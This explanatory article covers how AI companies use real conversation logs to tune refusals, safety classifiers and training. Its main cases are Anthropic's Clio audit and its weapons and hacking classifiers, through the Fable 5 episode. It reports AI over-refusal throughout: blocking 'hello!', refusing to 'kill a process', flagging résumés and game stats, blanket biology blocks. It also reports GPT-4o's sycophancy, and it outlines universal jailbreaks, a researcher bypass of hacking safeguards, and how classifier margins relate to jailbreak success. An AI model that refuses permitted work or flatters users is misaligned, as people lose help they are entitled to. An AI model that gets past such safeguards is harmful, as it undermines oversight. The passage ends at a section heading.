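# How AI companies use findings from real conversations to revise refusals, safety classifiers and model training

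## How findings from conversation logs change a model

Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, keep logs of users' conversations. They study these logs in bulk to find where the chatbot doesn't behave as they want, then use the findings to revise its instructions, the filters around it and the training of the next version. Engineers call these real conversations production traffic, as opposed to the test prompts that a company runs before release.

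In June 2026, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, started a session with Claude Fable 5 by typing "hello!". Fable 5 never answered because a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that flags requests or replies it scores as harmful, had fired, and the software passed the session to another model, Opus 4.8. The user complained that this happened at the start of nearly every session on the account, according to The Register's article *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026).

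In an outright refusal, the chatbot declines the request or a classifier blocks it, and the user gets no help. A fallback is a milder form of refusal that sends a flagged request to a less capable model. Over-refusal means declining or blocking a request that is harmless under the company's own policy. Under-refusal means answering a request that the policy says the chatbot should decline or handle differently. Both terms depend on the policy, so two companies can disagree about whether the same refusal was a mistake. If a user complains that "hello!" was blocked, the mistake is clear, but the company needs its logs to find out whether the fault affects one account or a tenth of them.

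### From logs to a finding

The company starts with a sample of conversations. A grader, a language model that follows a written rubric, labels what the user wanted, whether the chatbot refused, and whether the reply followed the policy. Using a model makes it possible to label a million conversations without staff having to read private chats. Software then groups the conversations by topic, as Anthropic's analysis tool Clio does, so that analysts can see which topics the refusals come from.

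Grouping conversations by topic can reveal faults that an overall refusal rate hides. For example, a grader might find refusals in 1% of all conversations, which could be what the policy intends. But if the chatbot refused in a third of the conversations in which people asked about their own blood tests, and the policy tells it to answer such questions, the company has found a fault and knows which topic it affects.

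A company that finds over-refusal in its logs still has to compare the rate with the one it wanted, which is rarely zero. In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It had concluded that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and a very broad classifier let it release the model for everything else while it worked on a narrower one. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had expected many false positives, meaning harmless items that a classifier flags. Logs from those weeks would have shown a lot of over-refusal that the company had planned.

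### What a company can change

The most basic change a company can make is to rewrite its policy on how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. The new policy affects the chatbot only once the company carries it into a prompt, a classifier or a training run, and how fast that happens depends on which of these it uses. OpenAI puts its rules on when a model must ask for confirmation before acting on a user's computer into the system prompt, the text that the company places ahead of a conversation. One benefit, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, is that the company can update the rules rapidly.

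Editing the system prompt takes hours at most. When an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI changed the prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours, according to its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, as quoted in the commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive*, describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than changes to training.

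A company can adjust a classifier quickly by moving its threshold or more slowly by retraining it. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the company acts on requests that score above the threshold. Moving the threshold requires no training, but lowering it stops more harmless requests along with more harmful ones, and raising it lets more of both through. To reduce both kinds of error, the company has to train the classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more precisely. Anthropic spent several weeks doing this for Fable 5's biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's rules (a document it also calls a constitution) to exempt harmless uses in detail, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, built new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

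Companies can revise safeguards faster when a problem is urgent, but the quick fix can have drawbacks. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's hacking safeguards. Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Adding a classifier doesn't change the model itself, so any request that gets past the classifier reaches the same model as before.

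OpenAI describes two stages of ChatGPT's training that follow pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. In the first, the company trains the model on examples of ideal replies written by people or other models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers can therefore change the model itself by changing the examples, adding or removing a reward signal, or adjusting how much each signal counts.

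A finding from logs can become a reward signal quite directly. For GPT-5, OpenAI took conversations representative of production data, scored the model's replies for sycophancy (agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant), and used the scores in training, according to the same system-card passage in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. Training is also the slowest route. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, about one every ten weeks. Because the same learned parameters produce every reply, changing one behavior can disturb others, so each new version needs broad testing.

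### Why hard tests cannot give rates

An offline evaluation runs a model on a fixed set of prompts before release and scores the replies. An A/B test gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their behaviour or ratings. In its A/B tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two replies people prefer, and patterns of use. An A/B test covers real users with real requests, but it measures only what those users do, and people can be happy with a reply that breaks the policy.

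A different weakness of offline evaluations is that companies choose the prompts for difficulty, though they have good reason to. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI found that its recent models scored close to perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the scores no longer showed which models were better. The company replaced the set with harder conversations from production, built around cases that its existing models handled badly.

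GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment on the harder set, which means that about 18% of its replies broke the rules. OpenAI also estimated how often this would happen in ordinary use by having GPT-5.5 write new final replies to recent real conversations. That estimate was about 0.056% of conversation turns, some 300 times lower. The rates differ because the harder set contains only difficult conversations related to harassment, whereas ordinary traffic consists mostly of recipes, code and homework. A more difficult selection of prompts would have produced a rate above 18% from the same model. OpenAI warns that error rates on the harder set "are not representative of average production traffic". It also describes its estimates for ordinary traffic as experimental and sometimes significantly biased, so the 0.056% figure is rough.

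Sets of difficult prompts can be used to compare models, with some care. If a company collects prompts on which its old model failed, the old model will almost inevitably do badly on them, and the new one will look better partly for that reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says two earlier models scored lower on one test because the company had designed the attacks to break earlier models. Graders also make errors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, against 0.943 for its predecessor, but OpenAI traced the apparent decline to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

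### When harmful requests are rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare enough. If 1,000 out of 1,000,000 conversations break the rules, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest will flag 950 conversations correctly and 3,996 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
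| Harmless | 3,996 | 995,004 | 999,000 |
| Total | 4,946 | 995,054 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 4,946 flags, 950 are right, so the classifier's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is about 19%. About four in five of the people it stops have done nothing wrong, because 0.4% of the 999,000 harmless conversations is a much bigger number than 95% of the 1,000 that broke the rules. If only 100 conversations broke the rules, precision would drop to about 2% with no change in the classifier. To make even half the flags correct with 1,000 violations, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.4% to below 0.1%.

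The flag rate, the share of traffic that the classifier flags, is a poor guide to how much harm there is. Here it is 0.49%, nearly five times the true rate of 0.1%. A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flag rate and dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-positive rate: (0.004946 − 0.004) ÷ (0.95 − 0.004) = 0.001, or 0.1%. The correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the company believes that rate is 0.3% when it is really 0.4%, the formula gives about 0.2%, double the true rate of harm. Graders that label logs also produce false positives and misses, so the rates they report for rare behaviours deserve the same caution.

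Misses are even harder to measure. The 50 missed harmful conversations are among 995,054 unflagged ones, or about one in 20,000. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random would most likely find none. This is one reason analysts search the logs by topic instead of relying on random samples.

Low precision can also be deliberate. Anthropic set Fable 5's hacking classifiers to flag some requests that it knew were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm a missed request could do. Four unnecessary fallbacks for each correct flag may be acceptable to keep a weapons recipe from someone, but would be far too many to prevent rude jokes.

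### Per message, per session, per user

A rate also depends on what the company divides by. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The user rate is seven times the message rate because one such message is enough to count a user, while all of that user's other messages add to the total that the message rate is divided by. The user rate is more useful for estimating how many people may need help, while the message rate is closer to what a classifier encounters.

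False alarms also add up across messages. Anthropic runs its checks on every request to Fable 5. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless messages, and the errors occurred at random, a session of 20 harmless messages would have about an 8% chance of at least one false flag. Someone who sent 200 in a week would have a 55% chance. An accurate per-message error rate could therefore look low even if more than half of heavy users were wrongly flagged every week.

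However, real errors cluster on particular topics and accounts, as happened with the "hello!" user. This means a smaller share of users encounter them, but those who do have a far worse experience.

A percentage reduction doesn't show how common a problem was or still is. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks could be a fall from 10% of biology questions to 1.5%, or from 90% to 13.5%, and a 13.5% rate would still annoy many students.

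### Learning from patterns and training on conversations

The steps described so far can happen without a user's words entering a model's training. Automated analysis of many conversations produces aggregate patterns and rates, and people decide what to do about them. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, its employees have no access to the raw conversations, and a pattern has to cover enough different users before anyone sees it, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* A separate version for safety work can link results to individual accounts, and a small number of authorised staff can see those results.

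Companies can also train directly on conversations, using the text or the user's rating of it to adjust the model. Their privacy settings mostly govern this use. OpenAI trains on chats from individual users unless they opt out, but it does not train on temporary chats. By default, it also does not train on data from business customers or from developers who use its models through the programming interface. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, the company may still train on the entire conversation.

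From September 25, 2025, Anthropic could train on consumer chats unless the user switched the setting off, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for Open Terms Archive. Previously, users had to switch it on. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, users who allow training also let the company keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic does not train on incognito chats whatever the setting, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, but if a user clicks a feedback button, the company can store the whole conversation for up to five years and use it for training.

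Under Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train the models its safeguards team works with, even if the user has turned off the model training setting. A harmless chat that a classifier flags by mistake can therefore be used to train safety systems.

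## Anthropic's Clio and the errors of its safety classifiers

If a mistaken flag can put a harmless chat into a safety system's training data, the company needs a way to find such flags. In late 2024 Anthropic used Clio, its tool for sorting conversations by topic, to look for them and published the results.

Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, runs on Claude models. A small model summarises the user's request in each conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out personal details. Software converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 of the nearest from outside it, then gives the cluster a name that distinguishes it from its neighbours. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, put the cost at about $49 per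 100,000 conversations. They also tested the tool on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew in advance, and it put 94% in the right category. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it put 84% in the right category.

### Scoring half a million conversations

For the classifier study, Anthropic randomly sampled 500,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between October 31 and November 13, 2024. A Claude model gave each one a concern score from 1 to 5. Under Anthropic's instructions, a friendly chat about favourite books scores 1, a heated but civil political debate 2, a controversial discussion that could escalate 3, possible self-harm 4, and explicit threats of violence 5. The paper's main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scoring model, but the appendix lists the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, so it is unclear which produced the scores.

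Tamkin and colleagues then calculated each cluster's mean concern score and its flag rate from Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so differences in concern account for roughly half of the variation in flag rates between clusters. Many clusters could therefore still depart from the overall pattern.

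The team was looking for clusters where the flag rate and the concern score disagreed. If a cluster has a high flag rate but a low concern score, the classifiers are probably stopping harmless conversations, and in the reverse case they are probably missing harmful ones.

### What the classifiers flagged by mistake

To find false positives, the analysts can cluster only the conversations that the classifiers flagged and look for clusters with low concern scores. One such cluster consisted of people asking for help with résumés and job applications, which often contain names, phone numbers, addresses and lists of employers. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that these personal details set off the classifiers, because they also often appear when someone is trying to target or track another person, which Anthropic's Usage Policy bans.

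A cluster of flagged résumés points to a systematic fault and suggests how to fix it, whereas a reviewer might attribute a single flagged résumé to chance. Training the classifier on harmless documents full of personal details would address the cause, which raising its threshold would not.

The classifiers also flagged several clusters of programming questions about security or networking. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the paper, adds web scraping (automatically collecting data from websites) to the list and explains that the classifiers misclassified such questions as hacking attempts. This error is hard to eliminate because defenders and attackers ask about the same things. Fable 5's new hacking classifier was still flagging routine coding in 2026.

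The classifiers also flagged too many conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Tamkin and colleagues don't give a cause, but their invented example lists a paladin's armour, a flaming greatsword and several kinds of damage. A classifier that relies heavily on words for weapons and injuries would probably flag it. Conversations about choosing profile pictures and headshots were also flagged too often.

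Anthropic published no false-positive rates for any of these topics. It reported that the classifiers "often" flagged résumés and game statistics, which could mean 5% of such conversations or 50%. The rates can't be calculated from the flagged conversations alone. For résumés, for example, the calculation also needs the number of résumé conversations that passed without a flag. The published chart of clusters is also of limited help because, to reduce clutter, it omits every cluster with a mean concern score below 1.75, and those clusters would contain the most obviously harmless conversations.

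### What the classifiers missed

The classifiers often failed to flag requests to translate sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's policy prohibited such translations. Tamkin and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the request itself looks like ordinary language work and only the pasted text is explicit. Another company might not count these as misses, since OpenAI's policy allows translations of hateful text.

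Anthropic gave figures for two other clusters. In one, titled "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", the classifiers flagged 60% of conversations. If every conversation in the cluster broke the policy, the classifiers missed 40%. If instead 20 of every 100 were tame and the classifiers correctly left those alone, they missed 20 of the 80 that broke the policy, or 25%. The cluster is still a good place to look for misses, but its title isn't enough to work out the miss rate.

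The classifiers flagged 31% of the other cluster, which was titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes". This title is vaguer, and "sensitive themes" could include much permitted fiction. Anthropic's chart also shows a cluster of "ethically unconstrained" roleplay for which the concern scores supported the classifiers' flags. The classifiers may have been reacting to particular wording, or the software may have split one topic into a milder and a harsher cluster.

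A classifier's miss also doesn't mean the user got what they asked for. Claude may have refused, or another safeguard that the study didn't cover may have intervened. The 60% and 31% figures describe one layer of protection, not how much harmful text Claude produced.

### Using clusters to find needless refusals

Claude can also refuse a harmless request with no classifier involved. Analysts can colour Clio's map of clusters by the share of conversations that ended in a refusal to show which topics have unusually high refusal rates.

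In a video released alongside the paper, four of the researchers explained what Anthropic does with such clusters. Willison (2024) transcribed the passage, which begins just before the 30-minute mark, in *Clio*, a post on his blog. Staff look at clusters with high refusal or flag rates and judge whether the requests were fine. When a cluster is "clearly an over-refusal", they add examples on its topic to Claude's training data. Anthropic hires people to write these example conversations and has models generate more, rather than taking them from users' chats.

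*Building a Privacy-Preserving LLM Usage Analytics System (Clio)*, the software company ZenML's written summary of the video of the talk, reports that Claude had refused to help a user "kill a process", the standard phrase for stopping a running program. It also reports the opposite error, in which Claude translated harmful material that it would have refused to write. The exact wording of these examples is uncertain, because ZenML paraphrases the speakers and gets McCain's surname wrong, and the passage that Willison transcribed doesn't include either example. Neither account gives the number of refusals or how far they fell after training.

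Writing new examples protects users' privacy, but staff may have to guess what triggered the refusals. Clio's summaries omit the user's exact words, and in this case the word "kill" alone probably triggered the refusals. A cluster titled something like "manage running programs" could have a high refusal rate with no sign of the trigger. Staff could easily guess "kill a process" and write examples that contain it, but guessing would be much harder if the refusals came from an unusual combination of topic and phrasing.

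### How far to trust a score from a model

Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the correct answer when they judged the classifiers. Human raters checked the score by rating 200 conversations on the same scale, and their ranking had a high correlation with the model's, 0.84. However, Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged half of these conversations, and the other half were a random sample in which most were presumably harmless. A model that could do little more than tell these two groups apart would get a fairly high correlation. The test also probably included very few harmful conversations that the classifiers had missed, which are the cases where the score matters most.

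The comparison can only reveal errors that the two systems don't share. If the scoring model and the classifiers both miss a new kind of scam, the cluster gets a low score and a low flag rate, and analysts have no reason to open it. Human reviewers could check for shared errors by reading random conversations from clusters where the two systems agree, though they would probably miss the rarest harms.

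The score and the classifiers also measure different things. The classifiers look for violations of Anthropic's policy, while the scoring model rates how worrying a conversation is. A conversation in which someone tells Claude about thoughts of self-harm would score 4 without breaking any rule. A request for a cheerful campaign leaflet would presumably score 1 or 2, but Anthropic's policy at the time banned using Claude for political campaigning. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be cases where both systems worked as Anthropic intended.

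Averages over a cluster can also hide errors. If the classifiers wrongly flag 10 harmless conversations in a cluster of 100 and miss all 10 harmful ones, the flag rate is 10%, the same as the share of harmful conversations.

Clio's biggest weakness is that it can miss rare harms. If a cluster contains 999 cooking questions that score 1 and one question about poisoning a relative that scores 5, its mean score is 1.004. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent. They describe its output as leads that need further checking before anyone bases a decision on them.

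Anthropic has since described Clio's bias more explicitly. In 2026 it let three outside research groups run studies through Clio and published its written guidance to them in *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). According to the guidance, cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". One reason is that, in its prompts, Anthropic asks the model to describe harms specifically and states a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to look for one, so ordinary legal guidance can end up in a cluster about "uncredentialed legal advice". Cluster names tend to reflect the most worrying conversations, which is another reason not to assume that everything in the "uncensored novel" cluster broke the rules.

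Anthropic recommends against using these open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is. Running the tool twice on the same data produces different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered several topics as of May 2026. Anthropic suggests sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the clusters to understand what each category contains. This guidance covers cluster names and sizes, not the 1-to-5 concern score, but the 2024 study relied on both. Anthropic also notes that the 2024 accuracy figures cover labels for a conversation's topic, and that it hadn't tested labels that judge Claude's behaviour, which would include labels for unnecessary refusals.

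### From findings to action

The changes that Anthropic has documented most clearly are account bans. They came from safety runs of Clio, whose results can be linked to accounts. For these runs, Anthropic also skips the minimum cluster size and the privacy check on cluster descriptions. Staff used them to find a network of automated accounts that produced keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the policy, so a classifier reading them one at a time had nothing to flag. Staff also removed accounts that resold access to Claude, and a group that used the same complex prompt for explicit roleplay.

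People made the final decision in each of these cases. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on a cluster, since a cluster about something harmful can include users who did nothing wrong. It also keeps the number of clusters secret, because an abuser could use it to estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

The evidence that the classifiers improved is much weaker. The paper explains how the findings could help improve them, but it doesn't describe a retrained classifier or a second measurement. A convincing test would have been to repeat the comparison a few months later and report the new flag rates for résumés and for the "uncensored novel" cluster alongside the old ones. The classifiers would need to miss fewer conversations without raising more false alarms.

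Later accounts describe how Anthropic uses Clio but don't fill this gap. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile in The Verge of the team that built it, reports that staff across Anthropic use Clio to see how well safeguards and reinforcement learning are working. McCain told Field that Anthropic made Clio an "important part of our safety monitoring stack" after the paper came out. In 2025 Anthropic also described a companion method, hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. This helps reviewers notice harms visible only across many interactions, such as click farms, and catch harmful uses that nobody had listed in advance.

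Most of the team told Field that they would like Anthropic to use their research more to improve Claude and its products directly, which suggests that using clusters to improve the model was still far from routine a year after the paper. In 2026, however, Anthropic used the same kind of tool to study how Claude gives personal advice, then changed the model's training to reduce sycophancy.

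## Anthropic's weapons and hacking classifiers, from 2025 to Claude Fable 5

The classifiers that Anthropic checked with Clio in 2024 covered many kinds of policy violation. The company has also built separate classifiers for the few misuses it considers potentially catastrophic, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and later adding hacking. These classifiers immediately cut off the reply or pass the request to a weaker model, so false positives directly affect users. Between early 2025 and late 2026, Anthropic rebuilt, tightened and loosened them several times, often because of how they performed on real traffic.

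### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic designed the first version of its classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a chatbot's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) worried more about these than about other jailbreaks. A novice would need correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would help much less.

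The team began with a constitution that listed what content to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. A model not trained to refuse then wrote requests and replies of both kinds. Software translated and rephrased them for variety, and the team trained the classifiers on the results. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed list essential for limiting over-refusal, presumably because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry can flag the whole subject.

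One classifier read the user's request, and the other scored the reply as the model wrote it and could stop it midway. Because a stop was final, a single mistakenly high score was enough to cut off a long, harmless answer.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post about the paper, reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic trained a version that refused less and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. A public trial in February 2025 produced one universal jailbreak.

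The revised version raised refusals on Claude.ai's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant. The sample is also too small to show which users were refused more often. If one conversation in 200 concerned chemistry, the sample would contain only 25 of them, and the classifiers could have blocked most of those while raising the overall refusal rate by less than 0.5 percentage points.

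Real conversations served only to test this system. The harmless requests in its training data came from contractors, not from production traffic.

### A threshold set on public chats

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a replacement that needed far less compute. They first made the designs equally strict so they could compare them fairly.

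The team ran a classifier over WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT, and set the threshold so that it flagged the 1,000 highest-scoring chats, or 0.1% of them. Two classifiers set this way are equally strict on these chats, so the one that stops more attacks is the better classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design and also built a single classifier that reads the request and reply together, because a reply can look harmless without the request. Both flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but this calibration carried over only roughly to Claude's production traffic, where the rebuilt design flagged 0.073% and the single classifier 0.038%.

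Classifiers with the same average flag rate can also affect particular users differently, such as chemistry students. One component of the new system, a probe, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, although all of them had the same 0.1% flag rate on WildChat.

### Escalating instead of refusing

The single classifier resisted attacks better than the 2025 design but cost 50% more to run. Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost by checking in two stages. A cheap first classifier screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a more accurate and expensive one. A first-stage flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users.

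In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot already computes while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation. The team trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) so that one odd word would not trigger a flag. When an exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores it, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

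The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which would mean about 500 refusals per million exchanges. If the probe had refused exchanges by itself at the same setting, it would have refused 110 times as many.

| System | Cost of safeguards, relative to the rebuilt 2025 design | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic flagged |
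|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, each a separate classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe first | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final system's 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. That comparison favors the new system, because the 2025 figure was an increase in refused conversations, measured on a small sample, for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, which covered the same weapons as the new system, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%. The final system flagged slightly more traffic than the two intermediate designs, but it needed less compute and resisted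 attacks better.

### Shadow deployment

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the new system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic and recorded which exchanges it would have stopped, but did not use those results to stop any. This method lets a company learn how often a classifier will flag its users' exchanges before the errors affect anyone, and test other thresholds on the recorded scores.

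The method counts flags but doesn't show which are mistakes. Anthropic's post calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. The two rates are probably close, since very few people ask Claude about weapons, but someone would have to label the flagged exchanges to separate them. A shadow run also can't show how users react to a refusal, such as whether they rephrase the question, complain or leave.

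### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with much broader classifiers. They covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier fired, Opus 4.8 replied instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

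Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic widened the block partly because it had begun to worry about well-funded groups as well as novices, and partly because its models could now do real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

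Five percent of sessions is high compared with the January figure of 0.05% of queries. If each session contained 20 requests and flags were random, a 0.05% rate would affect only about 1% of sessions. The average is also a poor guide to how often biologists are affected. If 3% of sessions touched on biology and every one of them fell back, the overall rate could stay below 5% while Fable 5 was useless for biology.

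Anthropic also made the safety margin, its buffer of blocked requests that are probably harmless, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The company sets the margin by choosing a score threshold, and the number of harmless requests blocked rises steeply as the margin widens. Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 requests from 0 to 1, and 100 of them are harmful. The company might see the following results (the numbers are invented).

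| Classifier | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 0.8 | 200 | 20 |
| Original, threshold 0.5 | 1,200 | 5 |
| Original, threshold 0.2 | 8,000 | 1 |
| Retrained on better examples | 1,200 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 15 more harmful requests and adds 1,000 false flags, or about 67 for each additional harmful request caught. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches only four more and adds 6,800 false flags, or 1,700 for each. The retrained classifier in the last row catches as many harmful requests as the 0.2 threshold did, with 85% fewer false flags.

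The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks disguise a request only slightly, so the requests they get past the classifier are usually ones in the margin, which Anthropic blocks only as a precaution. A jailbreak has to work much better to get through the requests that Anthropic most wants to block. If the company narrows the margin, the same slight disguise gets more dangerous requests past the classifier.

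### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that limited its help with developing AI systems, and Anthropic did not tell users when it was active. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage".

Anthropic reversed the decision within two days of release, in a statement that Willison (2026) posted on June 11. From that week, flagged AI-development requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged hacking and biology requests already did, and software developers using the model through the API would get a reason for each refusal.

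Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for its limits, so a visible one has to be sturdier and takes longer to build. An invisible one could be narrower and produce "very few false positives". Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The change had a drawback for the people who had asked for it. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the visible version had to be broader, so more ordinary machine-learning work would fall back while Anthropic tuned it.

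Secrecy also weakened the evidence for the low false-positive rate. Users can't report a mistaken flag if they don't know a classifier fired. They see only a worse answer and may blame the model or their own prompt. Complaints about hacking and biology fallbacks reached Anthropic because those fallbacks came with a notice.

### The tighter hacking classifier of July

After the Amazon researchers' bypass, the US imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. The controls took effect on June 12, three days after the launch. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on July 1 with the new hacking classifier.

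By Anthropic's account, the bypass had reached only the safety margin. It got Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's account is right, the new classifier did little to prevent real attacks. It closed a gap that had alarmed the government, but it also caused more false flags for programmers. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase when it announced the classifier.

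Many users concluded that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking group took a day to discover that the model had not changed and that the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A fallback therefore reduces quality and distorts user feedback, because users may blame the model for a decline caused by the classifier.

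### Rewriting the biology rules

Biology requests remained almost entirely blocked through July. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the over-blocking had become a running joke by then. Some users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

On August 7 Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that let Fable 5 answer far more questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework, and help doctors more with clinical tasks. Anthropic still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to the fallback model, and acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. It had also reduced the drawback of the fallback by sending flagged biology questions to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

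If the tests that showed an 85% drop in biology fallbacks resembled real traffic, the new classifier let through at least 85 of every 100 biology requests that had previously fallen back. Most of the people affected at launch were therefore probably asking about their health or homework rather than pathogens.

In August, Anthropic applied the figure to "biology-related fallbacks" in general, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to a narrower group, harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two rates would match only if such requests made up nearly all biology fallbacks. A researcher in molecular design may have seen no improvement.

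Rewriting the rules can't fully solve the problem for researchers, because a vaccine developer and someone planning an attack could send Fable 5 the same request, and a classifier that reads only the text can't tell them apart. Anthropic therefore offers Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, to professionals it has vetted through a Life Sciences Verification Program and a similar program for cybersecurity.

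### Looser hacking rules in September

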